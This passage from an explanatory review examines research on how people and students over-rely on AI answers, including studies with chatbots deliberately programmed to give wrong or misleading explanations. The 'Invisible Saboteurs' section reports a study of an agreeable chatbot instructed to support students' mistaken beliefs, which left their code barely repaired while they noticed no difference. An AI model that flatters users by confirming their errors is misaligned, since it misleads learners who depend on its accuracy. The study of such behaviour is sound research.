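The second study gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, the limit did not make them more likely to follow its answer (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). But in Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people in a hurry who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. When the AI was correct, its regular users still got 71.3% right under the limit, more than people without AI got when they had no limit.

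Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. This fits the formula, since payment raises L and feedback gives people a better idea of p. But the same people received both, so we can't tell which one helped. Even with both, people did much worse with a faulty AI than without one.

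Across the studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to follow them. Good reasoners can check a puzzle faster and more reliably, and people who enjoy thinking may hardly mind the effort.

### Why the published rates differ

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The paper itself also gives rates of 73% and 58%, which cover different groups of people:

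| Wrong answers followed | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | People with AI in the first study |
| 73.2% | Everyone with AI, all studies pooled |
| 57.9% | People who had payment and feedback |

All these rates count only the puzzles for which someone opened the chatbot and it was wrong. In the first study, people opened it for 52.8% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles set up that way (0.528 × 0.798).

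The rates are also weaker evidence about checking than the word "surrender" implies. The chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one, so a person who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as having surrendered. So would someone who checked the answer carefully but missed the mistake. Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so their rates measure overreliance rather than a lack of checking. The 15-point fall in accuracy better indicates how many mistakes the AI added.

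### Giving up "I don't know"

People who are unsure of an answer can also suspend judgement, which is often wise when checking would take too much effort. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

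The researchers deliberately chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong, and it answered incorrectly almost every time. Their results therefore don't measure how often AI is wrong in general. The three stronger models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, but all three failed on the hardest one.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded AI answers, and the rate was 44% without AI and 3% with it. A later experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, and the rate was 35% without AI and 1% with it.

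In the groups without payment, people with AI gave more answers but got only 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must have accepted its wrong answer when they had, or could have reached, the right one. In one experiment, people also reported their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

In three of the experiments, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the second of these, the researchers repeated the rule with every question. Among people with AI, payment then raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% and accuracy from 11% to 16%. Those who were paid also asked the AI for help less often. But people without AI answered "I don't know" to 41% of the questions under the same payment rule. At these rates, people without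 AI lost about half a cent per question, and people with AI lost about 6 cents.

Under this rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had both AI and payment were 74% confident on average, so answering made sense for many of them given what they believed, but they were overconfident. People without AI weren't well calibrated either, since they answered 79% of the questions with an average confidence of only 38%.

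Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that after reading a fluent answer, people feel they need to know less before they respond. That may be right, but they did not compare the AI with a human adviser or a reference book. People who look something up in an encyclopaedia also stop saying "I don't know", usually with good reason. So the experiments don't show that AI suppresses doubt more than other sources do.

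### Learning whom to trust

If people could tell a good AI from a bad one by using it, they would soon learn when to check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether they can, three of them with undergraduates. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of these with an adviser and could change their answers.

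In the first three experiments, the researchers told the adviser, GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fifth conversation, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

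| Switched in the fifth conversation | AI had been right so far | AI had been wrong so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, had seen the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, had not seen them | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, had seen the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct, had not seen them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an AI that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times (38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). With feedback, they trusted the accurate AI much more. That trust made them easier to mislead when the AI got something wrong, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. The Leicester student who stopped checking ran the same risk of being misled.

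People's trust in the AI also started high. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. A perfect record did not make people significantly more likely to adopt the AI's answer, but in the final conversation only 55% adopted the answer of an AI that had been wrong half the time. People mostly adjusted their trust by lowering it after seeing the AI's errors.

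Some people noticed that something was wrong but didn't act on it. In one group without feedback, people rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, yet they followed both equally. They had also resisted some of its false claims in the earlier conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

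People were somewhat less likely to be talked out of a right answer if they were confident in it. The researchers estimate that the AI would persuade roughly 82% of people to give up a right answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. People who said they knew the subject well were no harder to persuade, although few rated themselves as advanced. As in the puzzle experiments, people who enjoyed hard thinking were harder to persuade.

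The design made it unusually hard to judge the adviser without feedback. People got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing, and 45% of the answers they felt at least 90% sure of were wrong. The researchers also arranged for each person to have been wrong on half of the opening questions, so people couldn't judge the AI by how often it agreed with them. A student, by contrast, can test a chatbot on a familiar topic before asking about a new one. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies of human advisers, which found that people could sometimes recognise good advice without feedback. Their experiments show that feedback matters a great deal when people's own knowledge is a poor guide.

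### When deferring is reasonable

One objection is that it makes sense to follow an adviser who is usually right, as most of us do when we take a pharmacist's word without looking it up. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education also notes that deferring to a more accurate AI can be rational.

The results of the first puzzle study don't refute this objection. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without it. Following it did no harm overall because the puzzles were hard enough that people working alone did worse than the chatbot. Calibration did get worse, since confidence rose by 12 points while accuracy rose by only about 5.

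The third study answers it better because people who had payment and feedback could see the chatbot's mistakes and had a reason to care about them. They got 63.3% right with the chatbot and 64.2% without it. They would have done just as well by ignoring it, but they still followed most of its wrong answers. However, each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, which left little time to learn how unreliable it was.

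Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who followed their AI cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because it was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know it was unreliable, and nothing in the experiment indicated it. Someone whose usual chatbot is right most of the time could reasonably expect this one to be right too. The experiment shows that deferring to a bad AI does harm, but not that people were foolish to do it. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

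The best evidence on why people leave AI answers unchecked comes from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which some people watched the AI get four questions out of four wrong. They rated it as unreliable, yet 61% of them switched to its answer when it disagreed with them. Each question had only two possible answers, so disagreement from an AI with that record should, if anything, have made them more confident in their own. They had little confidence in their original answers and no money at stake, and some may have found the AI's argument convincing in itself. Still, it is hard to call this sensible trust in a good adviser. When people were sure of a correct answer and had seen the AI's errors, only 21% switched, which was not clearly more than chance.

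The groups without feedback had no outside evidence against the AI, so their trust was not obviously unreasonable, but nothing corrected it.

None of these experiments used an AI that was right 95% of the time, though that may be closer to the accuracy students get when they ask a current model about standard textbook material. At that accuracy, accepting the answer will often be the better choice under the formula for a student who only needs the answer. The main reason to check is then what the student would learn by doing it.

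### Quiz-takers and students

Most of the people in these experiments were adults doing a short task for a small payment, often online. The undergraduates in the adviser experiments took part for course credit and weren't studying the material. None of them would face an exam on it, so they had less to lose from a wrong answer than a student does. Students may therefore check more often than these experiments suggest, and the effects of payment suggest that higher stakes do help.

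Other differences suggest that students would check less on coursework than on a puzzle. A puzzle contains everything needed to check its answer, but a student who doubts a claim about protamine has to find a source and understand it. Feedback on coursework may take weeks, and a mark for the whole essay may not show which sentence was wrong. A student may also have used the same chatbot hundreds of times, so one bad answer may do little to change their trust in it.

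The physics and probability questions are the closest to schoolwork, partly because the AI explained its answers. In one of the adviser experiments, only 17% of people switched when they saw just a message naming the AI's answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question. Still, we can learn more from these experiments about why students might not check AI answers than about how often they don't.

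Students report similar behaviour themselves. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), some software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. One had used it for unfamiliar parts of a project and found it "changing a ton of things at once", which made it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Two of the students who got stuck asked the AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding.

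The formula suggests why this can reinforce itself. A student who accepts code without understanding it will find the next piece harder to check, so d falls and c rises. Checking then looks even less worthwhile, although the student now has more to learn from it. These accounts come from particular students, so they can't show how common the pattern is. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also uses cognitive surrender to interpret changes in how long students spent on maths problems and what they learned, but neither measure directly shows whether a student checked an answer.

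## What learners do when the explanation is wrong

A person learning statistics has more reason to notice a chatbot's error than someone asking about a film, who will probably never need the right answer. The learner also usually has a textbook to compare the explanation with. To find out whether learners do notice errors, researchers often plant them in an AI's explanations, because real errors can be too rare to study. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor and found only five factual errors. Experiments with planted errors can show how an error affects learners, but they can't show how often learners encounter one.

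### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how learners respond to a chatbot's errors, under conditions close to those of an ordinary online course. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot questions at any time. They could also use an online textbook and search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

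Learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for people whose chatbot made no errors.

The low reporting rate is striking because the researchers had told people to look out for problems, given them the means to check and offered them money. A student doing homework at night usually has only the means. But people who don't report an error haven't necessarily believed it, and the practice scores suggest that some had not. If every unreported error had misled the learner, errors would have spoiled about 85% of the answers that would otherwise have been right. Taking the middle of each range of scores, the actual loss was:

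1 − 27.5 / 63 ≈ 0.56

In a fair number of cases, learners did not report the chatbot's error but still got the problem right. They may have noticed the error and not reported it, ignored the chatbot, or guessed.

Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered self-efficacy, people's belief that they can succeed at a task. A student who follows an explanation carefully and still gets the problems wrong may conclude that they are bad at statistics.

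### Why learners missed the errors

In surveys and interviews, some participants said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works well for people who know the subject, but beginners often know too little to notice a conflict, and a beginner who already holds the same mistaken belief will see the chatbot's error as confirmation. Other participants, who were new to a topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

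*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on redesigning the chatbot, gives two further reasons. Learners can be overloaded, and they can put short-term gains first. Someone still working out what a standard deviation is has little attention left to check whether the explanation is right.

Errors affected some learners more than others. People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Scores on the practice problems fell most among women and among people who knew less statistics to begin with. The result for prior knowledge fits the reasons participants gave. The other differences need to be replicated in a larger sample before teachers rely on them.

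The study was a quasi-experiment, so the people being compared were not assigned to groups purely at random. Participants chose when to ask the chatbot for help. Those who asked most may have been struggling already, in which case they would have seen more errors but also scored lower without them. The researchers used Bayesian causal inference to estimate the effect of the errors themselves, but such statistical methods can adjust only for measured differences. Unmeasured differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap of at least 30 percentage points, though the gap's exact size is uncertain. The practice scores come from the learning session, so they don't show how long any false beliefs lasted.

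### Physics students and ChatGPT's own errors

An early study, *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), found a similar weakness without planting errors. The researchers chose four problems that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, could not solve directly. They adapted the problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and gave them to 39 university students, most of them in physics or engineering. Twenty-seven students could use ChatGPT, and 12 could use a search engine.

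Physicists judged about 22% of ChatGPT's answers correct, but the students rated 47% as good. The students recognised 91% of the correct answers but also accepted 57% of the wrong ones. The paper describes this 57% as more than half of all ChatGPT's answers, which cannot be right because the students rated only 47% of all answers as good. The numbers fit if 57% is the share of wrong answers, excluding those the students rated as neutral.

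Students using ChatGPT pasted the question in unchanged for 42% of their prompts, while students using a search engine did so for 4% of their searches. "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it," said one ChatGPT user. The ChatGPT group averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and the search group averaged 1.83. Both scores are low, and Krupp and colleagues accept that the problems may have been too hard to show how students normally behave. The search group was also very small and mostly took part online, and current models are far better at physics. The study is still useful because it shows that these students, who had studied the subject, accepted more than half of the wrong answers they gave an opinion on.

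### Misleading explanations for exam questions

A randomised trial avoids the doubts about who meets errors. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, divided 111 medical students at random into three equal groups. All of them answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, another had correct AI explanations, and the last had misleading ones, which often started from accurate premises and argued for a particular wrong option. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives these results:

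| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the promoted option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students with misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of all questions (0.91 × 0.70), compared with about 20% for students with no explanation (0.79 × 0.25). Correct and misleading explanations raised confidence by about the same amount. Students with correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those with misleading explanations were about equally confident either way, so they couldn't use their confidence to decide which answers to check.

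The students had finished their basic courses but had not started their main clinical training, and the questions seem to have been too hard for them. Licensing questions usually have five options, so someone who guesses would get 20% right, and a quarter of the wrong guesses would land on any particular wrong option. The group without explanations matched both figures almost exactly. The trial therefore tested people who had almost nothing to check an explanation against. This is an extreme case but a relevant one, because students often turn to a chatbot when they are stuck.

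Students also chose the wrong answer more often when the explanation was more convincing. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of students without explanations. On less persuasive items, 42% did, compared with 23% without explanations.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear, but the lack of benefit from correct explanations is puzzling. Students chose the promoted option 64% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations that argued just as directly for the right option should have led to nearly as high a score, yet students given correct explanations scored only 23%. Perhaps those explanations described the medicine and left students to draw the conclusion. If so, the trial compared explanations that pushed an answer with explanations that did not, and it exaggerates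 the imbalance between harm and benefit.

One draft of *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports another experiment with medical students, in which 257 students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with money at stake. The benefit and harm from explanations were nearly equal: they raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% with explanations from a correct AI and fell by about 21% with explanations from a wrong one.

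Whether explanations help overall also depends on how often the AI is right. If a correct explanation adds G to accuracy, a wrong one takes away H, and the AI is right a share r of the time, explanations help on balance when:

r × G > (1 − r) × H

This is the same as r > H / (G + H), which gives a break-even point for each experiment:

| | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | AI must be right more than |
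|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | 2 | 12 | 86% of the time |
| Columbia DBMI | 13 | 21 | 62% of the time |
| Khanna and colleagues | 4.3 | 4.6 | 52% of the time |

These thresholds are rough because the tasks and comparison groups differed. The two-point gain in Teng and colleagues' trial could also be due to chance, and if the true gain is zero, no error rate is low enough for explanations to help overall. Still, a current model explaining standard textbook material is probably right often enough to pass all three thresholds. The average student would then answer more questions correctly with explanations than without, but could still be badly misled by the few explanations that were wrong.

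### A chatbot that agrees with the student's mistake

In these medical experiments, the wrong idea came from the AI. Students also bring their own wrong ideas to a chatbot, and a chatbot that has learned to agree with users may confirm them.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The researchers planted four mistakes in each of two programs that trained a model to make predictions, and asked each student to fix them. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a note of the student's misconceptions, which another model had identified. The only difference was that the agreeable chatbot had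 instructions to support the student's beliefs.

In one of the programs, the model was so flexible that it fitted quirks of its training data. Suppose a student mistakes this for underfitting, which happens when a model is too simple to capture the pattern in its data, and asks how to fix it. The agreeable chatbot would tend to help the student make the model even more flexible, while the corrective one would tend to point out the mistake.

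The researchers tested each repaired program on new data and measured how much of a full repair's improvement it achieved. Students achieved 49.3% of that improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, a result not clearly better than leaving the program alone. Students ended up relying on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

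Before and after each session, students also rated 12 statements about the program, from a confident "false" to a confident "true". After using the agreeable chatbot, they did worse on a score that weighted each belief by confidence, but the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly. So the chatbot seems to have changed students' confidence more than their beliefs, and students are less likely to check a mistaken belief when they are confident in it.

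In interviews, 71% of students described no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated them equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They had used both within 90 minutes, so the difference should have been easier for them to notice than for someone who only ever uses one.

The sample was small, results varied widely between students, and the researchers had designed the agreeable chatbot to be worse than an ordinary one. They also had to encourage students to mention their own theories, because in pilot sessions, people who simply asked what was wrong with the code gave the chatbot nothing to agree with, and the two versions behaved much alike. Asking an open question therefore offers some protection. Working out an explanation first usually helps students learn, but sharing it with the chatbot exposes them to this kind of error.

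### What students say about checking

*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found that 75% of students acknowledged that models may give incorrect information and 72% said they would not blindly trust a model's answers.

Fewer claim to check consistently. Qutieshat, Annamma and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model use in dental education*, surveyed 454 final-year dental students in the United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Malaysia, Oman and Brazil. When asked how often they verified the accuracy of a model's answers, they replied:

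| Always | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 34.1% | 25.3% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

In an anonymous survey of students at six colleges, those who used language models more often did not report checking significantly more or less often. If experience taught students to check, we would expect the heaviest users to check most, though a single survey cannot show how anyone's habits changed. People tend to overstate their good habits in surveys, but these students were fairly frank, and about a quarter admitted to using a language model to help solve problems during exams. They came from colleges the researchers knew, so they don't represent their countries.

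For *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, Alazzawi and Lam (2026) interviewed 15 students, all of whom had encountered outdated or made-up answers from ChatGPT. Nine said it was hard to trust the answers without already knowing something about the topic, and eight described relying on it too much. One compared it to an addiction. At least two students therefore reported both difficulty trusting ChatGPT and relying on it too much.

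Scepticism does affect some of what students do. Several of the London students avoided ChatGPT when learning the foundations of a topic, and nine thought it inadequate for questions about treatment guidelines, for which students preferred official sources. Trainee family doctors in Germany were similarly cautious in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, where many said they formed their own idea of the diagnosis first and then used AI to challenge or add to it. These are self-reports, but some experimental evidence supports them. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a trial of warning labels, medical students gave advice attributed to ChatGPT less weight than people usually give to advice, according to the Saudi survey.

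General doubt about chatbots is less useful for judging a particular answer, because a student still has to find out which answers are wrong. The physics students had some doubts about ChatGPT's answers, rating their correctness at 58 out of 100 on average, but only about 22% of the answers were right. The Leicester medical students also knew that chatbots make errors, yet observers rarely saw them compare an answer with another source.

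Students could also be telling the truth about checking and still catch few errors. The share they catch is the share of answers they check multiplied by the chance that a check reveals the error. A student who checks half of all answers, and spots 30% of the errors in those, would catch:

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

The 30% figure is hypothetical, but the result matches the reporting rate in the statistics experiment, so the dental students' claim to check often is compatible with the statistics learners' poor results. If this is what happens, persuading students to check more would help, but even a student who checked every answer would miss most of the errors.

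### What it takes to recognise a wrong explanation

If you stir a glass of water with scraps of paper at the bottom, the scraps collect in the middle. Friction slows the water near the bottom, so it pushes outwards less than the spinning water above. Water then flows down the sides and inwards along the bottom, carrying the scraps to the centre. When researchers asked ChatGPT about this in early 2023, one of its answers was that stirring creates a current that lifts the scraps, which then sink and settle in the middle because the currents balance naturally. The answer reads well but gives no cause for the scraps to collect in the middle rather than elsewhere.

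Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, showed this answer to about 100 physics students, most of them in their first year. The students rated four answers to each of three questions. All the answers were attributed to ChatGPT, but the researchers had written the only fully correct answer to each question. Before seeing the answers, students estimated how well they would have done on each question in an exam.

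On an easy question about rolling and a harder one about waves, students rated the correct answer well above the others for accuracy, and the gap was larger among those who expected to do well. They also rated the wrong answers' language much higher than their science, so they noticed mistakes in a familiar subject even when the prose was good. On the paper-scrap question, which required them to combine ideas in a way they had not practised, students rated ChatGPT's answer about as highly as the correct one for wording and only somewhat lower for accuracy. Those who expected to do well were no better than the rest at telling the answers apart.

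The answers came from a very old model, and the students only estimated their own knowledge. They also had an easier task than most learners, because they had a correct answer for comparison and the researchers had asked them to judge accuracy. Even so, the study shows that knowing a subject can protect learners from errors in only some parts of it. These physics students could recognise errors about rolling and waves, but their knowledge was little help when the question was about a swirling glass of water.

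In a medical study that Columbia DBMI describes, laypeople and physicians did the same task. Wrong AI explanations misled the laypeople but left the physicians' accuracy steady, and resistance to them grew with clinical experience. Xu, one of the researchers, gives a likely reason in MIT IMES's article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Clinicians compare the AI's explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use it to form an opinion in the first place. Of the kinds of explanation the researchers tested, those written by language models raised clinicians' accuracy the least.

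*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found the same kind of difference among doctors. It tested how well physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from images of eardrums, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong advice did not mislead the most experienced physicians. The least experienced physicians started with the lowest accuracy and improved the most overall.

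Medical training alone does not guarantee this resistance. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked final-year students to judge ten answers by GPT-3.5, five of which were wrong. The students identified errors with 56% accuracy, according to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, when guessing would have given about 50%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse at diagnostic reasoning. This may be because an invented case can fall outside a doctor's experience, leaving the doctor with no firm diagnosis to compare with the suggestion.

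Students usually ask for an explanation because they cannot produce one themselves, which also makes it hard for them to test the one they get. In the statistics study, the learners who knew least lost the most when the chatbot was wrong. But the ear study found that inexperienced people can also gain the most when the advice is mostly right. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, suggests that teachers might keep chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce them later, such as when students revise for a test. That would protect beginners from errors they cannot see, but it would also withhold help when they need it most.

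## Whether reliance on AI weakens reasoning and checking over time

The worry that AI harms students' thinking can mean that students learn less from a task when AI helps, reason less while using it, or keep worse habits afterwards. Good experiments support the claim about learning, but only for some ways of using AI. The evidence that students reason less while using AI is fairly good for short tasks. Hardly anyone has tested whether worse habits last, so that claim is still mostly conjecture.

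### What students know once the AI is gone

The best-known evidence of harm comes from high school maths classes in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some students practise with an open chatbot based on GPT-4, while others had no AI. The students with the chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later test that everyone took without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that this largely removed the harm.

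Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, attribute the loss to missed practice. People acquire a skill by using it, and the open chatbot let students skip that practice. If this is right, the harm occurs even when the AI is correct, because copying a perfect solution skips as much practice as copying a faulty one.

Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found that secondary school students who relied on AI to study a text found the work easier but remembered less than classmates who took their own notes. Asking students to take notes as well as use the AI raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations.

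Melumad and Yun (2025) had people learn about a topic using either AI or web search, then write advice for a friend without either tool. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less distinctive advice, which readers rated as less helpful. According to Cash and colleagues, the researchers attribute these differences to search users having to open links and combine the sources themselves, while the AI did this for its users.

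A much smaller experiment found no such gap. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, had 20 students study two topics, the internet and the power grid, using ChatGPT for one and Google for the other, for up to ten minutes each. Experts who graded the students' essays found no broad difference between the two tools. But the students could look at their notes while writing, so the essays were a weak test of memory, and 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

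### Trials in which AI helped

Some experiments found that students learned more with AI. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study and write. AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points on the first unaided test and by 3.9 points a week later. Students without AI averaged 56.3% on the first test. Those with AI used an ordinary ChatGPT account with no special instructions, so AI can help students learn even without built-in restrictions.

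In the largest trial so far, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked teachers of subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own classes. Many built practice tutors or coaches that asked questions. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, and compared each class's exam scores with its scores in earlier years. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish study.

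The tools raised average scores by 0.26 standard deviations in the analysis of whole classes and by 0.32 in the analysis of individual students. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the 60th percentile. All the exams were supervised and in person, so students could not have used AI during them.

The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the class figure of 0.02 to 0.51. After registering their plan, the researchers also decided to exclude classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent AI use, which was sensible but removed ten sets of results. More importantly, students in the waiting classes could still use chatbots on their own, so the trial did not compare AI with no AI. It shows that a teacher's AI tools can improve on whatever students were already doing, but it provides little evidence about the effects of using ChatGPT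 alone.

Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor designed by researchers beat in-class active learning in a university physics course. In active learning, students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. This is a demanding comparison because active learning usually beats lectures.

### Why the results differ

One reason is time. In simple terms:

knowledge gained = minutes spent × knowledge gained per minute

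If a student learns 20% more per minute with AI explanations but studies for 35 minutes instead of 50, the student learns 16% less overall (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). This loss could not occur in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, because students with and without AI spent about the same time. The AI users in Melumad and Yun's study could choose when to stop, and they stopped early.

Two studies of homework fit this account. Contractor and Reyes describe research by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) on Chinese secondary students, in which exam scores fell among AI users, mainly those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same as those students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses records from ALEKS, a maths platform whose owner employs four of the authors, and also reports that students spent less time and learned less.

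Students can also spend the full time and learn little if the AI does the work for them. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that gave learners the same AI but steered some of them towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for example by withholding answers. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. These experiments are better evidence than comparisons between students who chose how to use AI. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, had it do the work outright, so the fading of their gains is suggestive at best.

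The effect may also depend on what learners already know. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. In another study, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on an unaided test. Like the physicians who resisted wrong explanations, experts may benefit from having their own ideas to compare with the AI's.

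Students overestimate beforehand how much AI will raise their later scores. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had not been allowed to use AI how much it would have raised their scores a week later. The students' average guess was 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect.

### What the meta-analyses can tell us

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, but the average effect of AI on learning means little if those studies measured different things. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the open chatbot would count as a large success if the meta-analysis used the practice scores, but as a failure if it used the test scores.

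Yan and colleagues raised doubts of this kind about the meta-analysis of 69 studies. Li and colleagues, who ran the 19-university trial, similarly object that many studies in the wider literature measured performance while students still had the AI, covered only hours or weeks, or did not assign students at random. They cite a critique by Weidlich and colleagues (2025), *ChatGPT in education: An effect in search of a cause*.

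By contrast, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviewed 70 studies specifically to collect risks, and reported over-reliance and weaker independent learning skills. Because of this focus, the review can show which harms researchers have reported, but not whether they outweigh the benefits.

An average effect across studies is not much use to a teacher until enough studies describe clearly what students did with the AI and test them without it. The individual experiments are more useful, and they show that students tend to learn less when AI does the work they were meant to practise, and can learn more when it explains or guides.

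### Thinking less while the AI is there

The experiments on cognitive surrender showed that many people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers within a single session. In *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), 91 university students used either ChatGPT or a search engine to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), students who wrote essays with AI showed less activity in brain networks linked to creativity and cognitive control, and later remembered less of what they had written.

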